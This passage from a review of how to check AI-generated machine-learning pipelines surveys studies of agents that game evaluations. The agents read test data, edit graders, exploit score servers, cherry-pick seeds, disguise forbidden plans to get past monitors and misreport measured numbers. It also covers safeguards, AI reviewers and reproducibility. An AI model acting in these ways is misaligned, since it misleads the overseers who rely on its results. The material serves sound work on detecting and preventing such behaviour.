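| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The overall rate was 57.1%, with 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies, and only 16.3% on the coin flips. Kimi K2.5's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in some runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, the rate was 46.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags in PostTrainBench but took the shortcut in most of its runs here, so the absence of flags on one benchmark is weak evidence about how a model will behave on another.

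Prasad and colleagues also count ordinary optimisation that fits the public score but fails on the hidden test, so not all of this is cheating in the everyday sense. A company that planned to keep using the same robots would want the program to look up each robot's history, and a prompt that only asks for a good score doesn't rule that out. The results under the validity rule are harder to excuse, because the rule names entity overlap. The distinction matters less to a reviewer, since the public score is misleading either way.

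In the runs that both judges had flagged, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned whether its method was valid in about a third of these runs but submitted the result anyway. Searching the run log for such doubts is therefore an easy check. Asking the agent to express them didn't help. When Prasad and colleagues required agents to judge the validity of every experiment, the rate was 56.3%, compared with 55.6% without the requirement.

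Specific prohibitions may work better than general warnings. In a small trial, the team removed from PostTrainBench's prompt the four rules against particular kinds of cheating. Without them, the agent cheated in four of five runs, and one model reached 99.4% on the Python benchmark after two hours. None of the four runs with the rules showed cheating.

The hidden test clearly separated the flagged runs from the others. On the tasks with numeric targets, the typical prediction error grew by a median of 1.005 between the public and hidden tests in the flagged runs, and by 0.012 in the others. The judges had seen the hidden results, so their flags were bound to agree with those results to some extent. Still, a gap that large would alert a reviewer who had read neither the code nor the log.

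### How newer models compare

Rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the model and on what it can see. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 30.4% of its runs on one set of research tasks but in 0.7% on a set of software tasks. This may be because o3 could see how the research tasks were scored. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and examines 3,810 successful attempts by newer models on five benchmarks.

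On one of these, a set of software repairs, they measured the share of solved tasks in which at least one successful attempt had exploited the evaluation. For Anthropic's models, the share rose from 24% with Opus 4.7 to 73% with Fable 5, then fell to 11% with Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's, it rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The most common exploit was reading the reference solution in a project's edit history, as one of EvoTrainer's models had done. The test conditions varied between models, so these changes may not be due to the models alone.

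Honest models can score lower than dishonest ones. Fable 5.1 solved 13 fewer of the matched tasks than Fable 5, and on 12 of those 13 Fable 5 had broken the rules. Someone who compared only the scores would have preferred the older model.

Current models still differ widely in how often they take shortcuts. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published tests with 25 scenarios in which an agent could take one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A reviewer should therefore find out which version of which model wrote the pipeline, and look for results on that version.

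### Nine agents on one research problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which gave agents an open research problem instead of an engineering task. The problem, *weak-to-strong supervision*, is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

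The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters and the student one with four billion. They had to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

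Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents designed their own experiments, shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

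The server allowed unlimited submissions, and the agents gamed it in several ways. They found patterns in the maths and coding data that revealed the answers without any help from the teacher. For coding problems, they also ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest run, and some worked out hidden labels from small changes in the score. None of the researchers had predicted any of this, and when they tried to patch the environment, the agents found new exploits. Capping submissions suppressed the behaviour only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it identified as hacks.

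The agents used the test set to choose among methods, so 0.97 is not an independent result. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on other data, allowing changes only to the settings. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at coding.

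The gains also didn't carry over to production. When Wen and colleagues applied a method from the study to Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that. But according to the full report, it was a different method, with a PGR of 0.78, so the production test didn't cover the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, and they tried only one simple way of getting it.

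Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and spent far less time checking them than it would have taken to invent them. One method, for example, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best match the way the strong model already groups similar examples. A person can follow this idea, though Wen and colleagues call it alien. They expect that ideas will eventually become hard to verify if agents are rewarded only for results, at which point science would be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

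### A stricter evaluation

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), was much better protected against unearned scores. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models out of ten undesirable behaviours, including deception, flattering agreement and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and every method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

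Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For a benchmark where the untrained model scores $b$ and the trained model $s$, out of a possible 1, the share of the gap closed is

$$c = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is much lower than the ordinary average when one share is small. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so an agent gains little by gaming one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

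The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They didn't know about another benchmark, which the operating system blocked them from accessing. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper once results came in. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data or help from larger models, and another compared the code with the paper. A separate program then scored the trained model and rejected any code that had changed since approval.

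According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. These figures seem to come from the benchmarks the agents were optimising. On the hidden benchmarks, which are better evidence, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The gains also held on models at least 1.8 times as large and in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

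The agents also scored higher than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and reporting the best of about 150 attempts by itself inflates the agents' score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these became a reported result. The low rate can't be credited to the safeguards alone, because the model and the tasks had changed since April. The rate also depends on how much cheating another copy of Opus 4.8 detected when it read the logs.

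The check on general abilities was meant to reject any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a method failed only if the score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The study also tested a setup closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours brought that model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scores 72% after Anthropic's full training. This result is more promising than the one in April, but the 65% comes from the same simulated conversations the agent was optimising against, not from a hidden test.

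All of this requires a benchmark for the behaviour in question. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of tasks without clear evaluation criteria. Agents could then produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without attempting sabotage.

### Protecting the evaluator

A reviewer who wants to rely on a score needs at least one evaluation that the generator could not reach. The test data should be on a machine or account that the generator can't access, because PostTrainBench showed that telling it not to look isn't enough. For the robot, someone could create 200 new rooms after the generator has finished and compare the results with those in the original 20. If the reviewer sends the pipeline back for improvement whenever it fails, the hidden rooms gradually become part of the search, and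 the reviewer needs new ones.

The evaluation code should be finalized before the search begins and run where the generator cannot change it. In early trials of PostTrainBench, one agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its scores. The reviewer can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the code at the start and check that it matches at the end. The edited chat templates show that this check has to cover every file that affects the score, including any that arrive with the trained model.

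Blocking a known exploit may not be enough. Luo, Luu and colleagues repaired tasks from two benchmarks and found that closing one route to the protected information could leave another open. They recommend replaying the old exploit to confirm that it fails, then running fresh agents on the repaired task and examining every success. After the final repairs, none of these agents reached the protected information, and the judges accepted all the successes as legitimate. This evidence comes from only three case studies.

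The training data needs its own check, because a generator can copy test questions in altered form. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared its training data with 30 benchmarks, looking for exact copies and also for paraphrases and translations, which a plain text search would miss. The 20,671 examples it removed were only 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of the total. The equivalent for the robot is to check the training rooms for copies of the test rooms, including rotated and mirrored ones.

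A match alone doesn't prove that the score is inflated. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang and Qin, 2026) distinguishes exposure during training, retrieval during the test and leaks through the surrounding software, each of which requires different evidence. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on benchmark problems than on matched controls, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true difference could have been zero. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a related benchmark, separately records whether an agent could have reached forbidden material, whether it did and whether it used it.

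The reviewer can also check where the model came from. If the generator was supposed to train a policy from a given starting point, the reviewer can compare the final weights with that starting point and with published models that do the same job. This would expose an agent that had submitted someone else's finished model. The run log helps here, and Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* now requires one for every successful attempt on its leaderboard.

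A run shouldn't count once an audit confirms a violation. *MMPostTrainBench* replaces the run's score with the untrained model's score before averaging. Suppose three runs score 60%, 60% and 90%, the untrained model scores 10%, and the audit finds that the 90% run used test data. The average falls from 70% to 43%. This is a reasonable way to rank generators, but a reviewer deciding whether to accept the pipeline from the 90% run should reject it.

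Finally, the reviewer should test the result in a second setting that differs in more than its data. In the April study, methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on the harder test questions, because those contained the same patterns. A robot that exploits unrealistic friction in its simulator would likewise pass in any number of new rooms in that simulator. To catch this, the reviewer would have to change the friction, use another simulator or put the robot in a real room.

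## Using another AI model as the reviewer

The cheating rates in the previous section rely mostly on language models to read the run logs, because the logs are often too long for people to read in full. Someone who receives a generated pipeline can likewise give its code and log to another model and ask what is wrong with them. The value of the answer depends on how many real faults the model finds and how often it reports faults that don't exist. Researchers have measured both by giving models material whose faults the researchers already knew.

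### Finding reward hacking in a run log

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) introduced HackBench, a set of 169 run logs from agents working on 13 machine learning research tasks. Every log contains reward hacking, which occurred naturally in 41 of them. In the other 128, a language model inserted the offending commands and adjusted the later outputs to match. The hacks include adding the test set to the training data and editing the grader so that it keeps the best seed's score instead of the average.

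The median log has over a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of commands at fault is one. A person reading at ordinary speed would need about 11 hours to finish such a log. The reviewing model has to read all of it and return the numbers of the commands at fault.

Recall $R$ is the share of offending commands that the model finds, and precision $P$ is the share of the commands it names that really are at fault. The *F1 score* combines them:

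$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

HackBench calculates recall, precision and F1 for each log, then averages each one across logs. If one command is at fault and the model names it along with two others, recall is 100%, precision is 33% and F1 is 50%. If the model names only a neighbouring command, F1 is zero.

| Reviewing model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
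| Muse Wonder | 61.5% | 65.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0% | 68.6% | 54.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.7% | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5% | 54.6% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3% | 33.0% | 37.4% |

On average, even the best model missed more than a quarter of the offending commands in each log. GLM-5.2 came last, although it had inserted the hacks.

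All 169 runs in the set are dishonest, so these figures don't measure how often a model would wrongly flag an honest run. A model that flagged every run would be right every time. The best model's precision of 69.7% doesn't measure this either, because it covers only commands within dishonest runs.

In another respect, the scores may be too harsh. A model that correctly judges a run dishonest but points to the wrong command gets zero for that log, though its warning would still be useful. GPT-5.6 Sol also screened the logs for candidate natural hacks before people checked them, so the benchmark is missing any natural hacks it overlooked.

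### Judging the design of an experiment

An agent can avoid every kind of cheating in HackBench and still run an experiment that doesn't support its conclusion. For example, if the generator tuned its own robot controller for fifty rounds, left the baseline at its default settings and reported the difference as an improvement, no single command in the log would look wrong.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise such flaws. They used language models to extract experiment designs from prominent machine learning papers and to plant one flaw in a copy of each. A typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the edit changes about 2% of the text. The flaws include unfair comparisons, measurements that don't fit the claim and leaks from the test data.

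A reviewing model compares both versions and picks the sounder one. It gets credit only if it picks the original in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the 1,858 pairs. The older Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order counted separately, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of the pairs. Its other correct answers changed when the two texts were swapped.

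The models often noticed the flaw and then dismissed it. One model recognised that a design leaked information to the method under test, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. Others favoured flawed versions because they were more specific or closer to common practice. A model's list of concerns may therefore be more useful than its overall verdict.

People with graduate-level training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, one person per pair. From this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. Of the checked pairs that three leading models all got wrong, only 66% were valid, so some of the models' apparent errors are probably errors in the benchmark. The team had also removed pairs that were easy for several models, which lowers the scores.

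Still, someone with a generated pipeline has no corrected copy to compare it with. When models rated each design separately from 0 to 100, none did better than Opus 5, which rated the original higher in 68.8% of pairs. Guessing would achieve 50%.

### Where ordinary programs beat models

Some faults take no judgement to find. A few lines of code can check whether a test room also appears in the training data, or whether a reported number matches the log.

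*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) compared such fixed checks with a model reviewer on scientific work. An AI agent ran the study and wrote it up under Dong's direction, and no person rated anything. But software tests or planted faults determined which items were faulty, so the main results don't depend on a model's opinion.

One experiment used small packages, each with a program, its log, a results file and a report. In 49 packages, some of the numbers did not match. In 25 others, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results and the report. The fixed checks caught all 49 mismatches but none of the 25 consistent errors, because every number matched its source. The model caught 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. For example, one report gave a value as 1,000, but the model calculated it to be 1.

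On tables of scientific data, a program written from the documentation caught 92 of 140 planted faults and raised no alarms on 140 clean tables. The model caught 65 and flagged four clean tables. Together they caught 112. The model found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a program can find easily. But it noticed that an average atomic radius of 1.6 picometres was impossible for atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres. The average had been converted to another unit, and the program had no rule for that.

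*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) makes a similar comparison between a script and a language model. The script found all 24 flaws planted in models that predict patients' outcomes, and the language model found 23. The script relied on a list of established medical factors that people had supplied. Fixed checks are very good at finding flaws that somebody thought to look for, so a reviewer should write them first and then use a model to look for other flaws.

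### How many alarms are real

Related work that Dong cites found that models detect planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time, but also flag 17% to 50% of correct scripts. Suppose 10 out of 100 scripts are flawed and the model catches all 10. If it also flags 17% of the 90 correct scripts, or about 15, then about 40% of the 25 flagged scripts are actually flawed. If it flags 50% of the correct scripts, or 45, then only about 18% of the 55 flagged scripts are.

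The range comes from *The Replication Trap* (2026) by Chelate and Heuer, posted on clawRxiv, a platform where AI agents publish papers autonomously. This makes it a weak basis for a general estimate. But Dong's own measurements on correct code include rates of 16%, 36% and 69%, so the range is plausible for some kinds of review.

If $q$ is the share of items that are faulty, $R$ the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags and $F$ the share of correct items that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

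$$\frac{qR}{qR + (1-q)F}.$$

The last column below applies this formula to Dong's results, with one item in ten faulty.

| Material and reviewer | Faulty items flagged | Correct items flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code, model | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17% |
| Scientific code, model given the whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% | 12% |
| Scientific code, model given one step | 72.8% | 36.0% | 18% |
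| Data tables, model | 46.4% | 2.9% | 64% |
| Data tables, model and program | 80.0% | 2.9% | 76% |

The code results combine eight readings, and the data results combine four. In both cases, an alarm in any one reading counts as an alarm in the combined result. The general programs had already passed the tests that their author could see, so the remaining faults were relatively hard to find.

In the first row, it also means little when the model raises no alarm. Out of 100 programs, the model would leave about 83 unflagged, and 7 of those would be faulty. That is 8.5%, only slightly better than the 10% expected without any review.

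The two rows on scientific code cover the same programs, reviewed by the same model. When the instructions described a whole research problem, the model flagged correct programs for a single step because they didn't solve all of it. It flagged far fewer correct programs when the task was reworded to focus on that step. Someone who asks a model to review only the robot's reward function should likewise tell it that the rest of the pipeline is elsewhere.

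The share of faulty items matters just as much. Suppose a model catches every fault but also flags 17% of correct items. If 57% of runs involve reward hacking, as in BAITBENCH, 89% of the runs it flags would involve reward hacking. If 2.4% do, as in Anthropic's August study, the figure falls to 13%.

Reports of low false-alarm rates may measure the share of objections that are false rather than the number of false alarms per paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged the objections that AI reviewers raised to 15 machine learning papers without planted errors. For six of the nine reviewers, under 10% of the objections were clearly false. But one setup with GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections, of which 12 were false, an average of 0.8 per paper.

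The prompt can also make a reviewer's yes-or-no verdict uninformative. All six models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) criticised every valid statistical claim when asked to review it for problems. False alarms can overwhelm the people who have to check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, permanently ended their rewards for security bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026).

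### Shared blind spots

Two reviewers that each miss 30% of faults will together miss 9% ($0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$) if they make their mistakes independently, but still 30% if they have the same blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this argument to a model that reviews code from its own model family, because the reviewing and writing models share an architecture and training data.

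Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a panel of models really has. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and estimated the number of effectively independent votes as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi},$$

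where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The whole panel was no better than its best member.

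People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But panels of models also made correlated errors on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models comparing pairs of answers were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Two versions of one model that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A reviewer from another model family is therefore likely to add more than a second copy of the same model, but less than an independent reviewer.

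Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model, using 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Given how many errors the Opus and GPT-5.4 reviews each found alone, they would together have found about 64% if their chances of finding each error had been independent.

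GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A weaker model from another family did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. The scores also depended heavily on chance, since three runs of the same Opus review found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Song's automatic scoring could credit a finding just for naming the right line, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

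Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, also found that capability mattered when the reviewer could rewrite the code. On 116 programming problems, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% alone. When it reviewed its own drafts without running them, it fixed three and broke three. When GPT-5.5, the weaker programmer, reviewed Opus's drafts, it fixed three and broke 13. Opus's review of GPT-5.5's drafts raised the success rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. If a reviewer may edit the pipeline rather than only report problems, its mistakes can introduce new faults as well as waste someone's time.

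These results may not hold for future models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that they favour answers from models similar to themselves. Better reviewers could therefore miss fewer faults, but the faults they miss could more often be ones that other models also miss.

Agreement among reviewers is especially unreliable when they all have the same incomplete information. If the generator wrongly describes the waypoint as optional in its problem analysis, and the reviewers see only that analysis and the code, they will find that the code matches the analysis. They can catch the error if they also have the original task description and it covers the point. Dong's first three sets of reviewers all missed the same 57 faulty programs, and two models judged that 44 of these depended on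 behaviour the specification did not define.

Running a test can settle a question that more reading cannot. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, agreed that a piece of security software had a particular weakness, but a single test showed that it didn't. Dong's own project had a similar problem. Automatic checks confirmed that reviewers saw the same program under every condition, but it was the wrong program, and the agent running the study noticed only after 384 readings.

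A generator might also deliberately place faults where a reviewer is likely to miss them, so detection rates measured on ordinary mistakes could overstate how many of these faults the reviewer would catch.

### The case for AI review

Without an AI reviewer, often nobody reads the material at all. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a review added 12 to 25 cents per problem and took about 30 to 75 seconds. Reading a million-character log costs more, but far less than 11 hours of an expert's time. A model can read every candidate in a search, including the unsuccessful ones, while a person would have to choose a few.

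A model's warnings can be useful even when many are false, because checking a flagged command is much quicker than searching for a faulty one. If a model flags three commands out of 264 and one of them trains the robot on the test rooms, the reviewer can confirm this in minutes. This works only if the reviewer still makes an independent judgement. In a study of people checking published research, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that AI assistance was associated with detecting fewer major errors, though they think AI could be useful where cost or scale rules out human review.

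Models are improving quickly at this work. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, recall on HackBench rose from 55% to 73% and precision from 59% to 70%. On *Tampered ML*, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 was 35 points. A failure rate from a year ago may be a poor guide to a current model, so it is better to measure the model at hand than to rely on a published figure.

### Calibrating the reviewer

To calibrate a reviewing model, testers have to give it material like what it will review, with known faults in some of the items. For the robot, they could copy a pipeline that people have already checked carefully, leave some copies unchanged, and add one fault to each of the others. The fault might be a bonus the robot can collect repeatedly, a missing observation of people on the route, or test rooms mixed into the training data. The faults should vary in how hard they are to detect, because a model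 that catches a bonus of 1,000 points may miss one of 0.1.

Whoever runs the calibration should also read every alarm on a clean copy before counting it as false. In Dong's experiment with reports, the model flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean packages, and in 8 of them it had found a real defect that the study had introduced by accident.

Any test of the reviewer must use the model version, instructions and rule for what counts as an alarm that the reviewer will use later. In Dong's study, adding one sentence telling the model to look beyond the visible tests raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. Another model flagged under 4% of faulty programs when only its most serious objections counted, and 59% when any objection did. The same change raised the share of correct programs it flagged from 3% to 34%.

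One run isn't enough, because results vary. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that two runs of the same AI code review test found 15 and 20 of 24 planted defects. Repeated runs show how stable the reviewer's results are, but it also needs to be tested on a wider range of faults. In the clinical audit, the three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so 72 runs provided only as much evidence as 24.

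Suppose the reviewer prepares 20 faulty and 20 clean copies of the robot's pipeline, and the model flags 16 of the faulty ones and 3 of the clean ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 15%. If one in ten real pipelines is faulty, about 37% of its alarms will be real, and about 2.5% of the pipelines it passes will have a fault.

With 3 alarms on only 20 clean copies, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Even if the recall is exactly right, the share of alarms that are real could be anywhere from 74% at the lowest false-alarm rate to 19% at the highest. Testing more clean copies would narrow both ranges. The calibration also has to be repeated when the reviewing model changes or when a new generator starts making different mistakes.

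## Reproducing the result

A reviewer can't tell from reading the code and logs whether the result would recur if someone repeated the work. To check, they can rerun the saved code with the same seed, retrain with new seeds, or have the generator produce the pipeline again. People use "reproducible" for all three, although each tests something different.

| Test | What it shows | What someone must have stored | What gets in the way |
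|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with the same seed | Whether these files produced this agent | Code, data, seeds, software versions, type of hardware | Missing files, rounding differences between machines |
| Retrain with new seeds | Whether the design works reliably or the run was lucky | The same, plus the baseline's code and settings | The cost of many training runs |
| Regenerate the pipeline | Whether the generator would find an equally good design again | Task description, prompts, tools, limits, exact model version | Random sampling, unrecorded model updates, withdrawn models |

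### Rerunning the saved code

If a rerun yields identical weights, the reviewer knows that the code they read produced the agent. This doesn't show that the design is good, because the same seed would also reproduce a lucky result.

DiscoRL's developers made their training deterministic. This takes more than setting one seed, because the simulator and the graphics processor can also introduce variation. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) studied such sources of variation one at a time in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

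Rounding is the hardest source of variation between runs to remove. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware. In reinforcement learning, a tiny difference can change which of two nearly equal actions the agent chooses. The agent then collects different experience, and the two runs diverge.

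The simulator can also affect whether a rerun gives the same result. According to *Reproducibility and Determinism*, a documentation page for the robot-training simulator Isaac Lab, scenes with rigid bodies give identical results on the same hardware and software version. Results can vary between hardware configurations, and the physics engine doesn't guarantee determinism for cloth and other soft bodies. So if a rerun on a different machine produces different weights, that is weak evidence that anyone swapped the files.

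### Details that papers leave out

Someone who has only a description of an algorithm must write their own implementation, and differences between implementations are a bigger obstacle to reproducing a result than rounding. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three existing implementations of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, with the same settings. The average returns on the simulated HalfCheetah robot were 1,939, 834 and 205.

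Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, traced part of this problem to particular lines of code. They found nine details in the standard PPO program that the PPO paper barely described or omitted, such as rescaling the rewards, choosing the initial weights in a special way and gradually lowering the learning rate. They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without such details, using at least 80 agents for each average:

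| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Adding the implementation details changed the return by up to 557 points on Walker2d, about 420 on Hopper and 444 on Humanoid. Switching between PPO and TRPO changed it by at most 242, 99 and 224 points, respectively. On Humanoid, TRPO, the older algorithm, beat PPO once it had the same details.

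The clipping in PPO's formula, which most people considered its main innovation, mattered less than expected. A version without clipping, but with the best combination of the other implementation details, scored slightly higher than standard PPO on Humanoid (831) but lower on Walker2d (2,867). A reviewer of a generated pipeline should therefore insist on the exact code rather than rewrite it from the generator's summary.

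Even the original code often isn't enough. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a measured result as

$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the expected result of the experiment as specified, $D$ is a persistent shift caused by departing from the specification, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. Averaging many runs shrinks the effect of $\varepsilon$ but leaves $D$ untouched. If someone trains the robot with the wrong learning rate, a hundred seeds will give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

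ReproBridge tries to reduce $D$ by preserving what the first person or agent to reproduce an experiment had to find out. Coding agents running on Claude Opus 5 read a paper and its code, write down exactly what they are going to measure, and then get the experiment to run. They record each repair, and separate reviewing agents challenge the work at several stages. The finished package has four parts:

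- repaired code
- instructions for setting up the software, data and any trained models
- scripts that launch each experiment and extract its result
- a guide that explains the settings, the repairs and any conflicts between paper and code

Wang and colleagues tested the packages on 1,029 results from 36 machine learning papers. Agents in fresh sessions received either the original code or the package. A result counted as reproduced if it fell within an interval based on five reruns by people and if an AI auditor found no violation. Across four models, the average success rate was 76.4% with the original code and 92.6% with the package. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved the most, from 67.6% to 90.8%, while Opus 5 rose from 89.2% to 94.7%.

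In one case, the original code silently gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent using that code reported an error measure of 8.898. With the package, it got 2.288, close to the published 2.303. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues removed one part of the package at a time. Success fell by 3 to 5 points, with the largest drop when they removed the repaired code.

These success rates apply only to results known to be reproducible. The team started with 1,463 results and dropped 434 because human reruns didn't match the paper or people couldn't run the experiment at all. Packages can preserve a mistake. In the first evaluation, 813 failures became successes, but 136 successes became failures. Building a package cost about $140 per paper in model fees, which is modest for a pipeline that several people will need to check.

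The auditor was necessary because an agent can report a matching number without measuring it. In one test, an agent measured a training time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206, its own projection for the full dataset. Two people checked 818 outcomes and judged 39 invalid. OpenAI's Codex caught 31 of the 39, a recall of 79.5%, and Claude caught 24, or 61.5%. Each wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid outcomes. With so few invalid cases, the true recall could plausibly be 64% to 89% for Codex and 46% to 75% for Claude, so it isn't certain that Codex is the better auditor.

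### Retraining with new seeds

Reinforcement learning results were sensitive to the random seed long before language models began writing the algorithms. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly on a standard test ($t = -9.09$, $p = 0.0016$), so a reader could reasonably have concluded that they came from different algorithms. Yet every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

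More recent guidance is stricter. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) write that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed. In one of their examples, DQN on a small navigation task, about 5% of agents fail badly. Ten runs will miss such a failure with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 59 runs.

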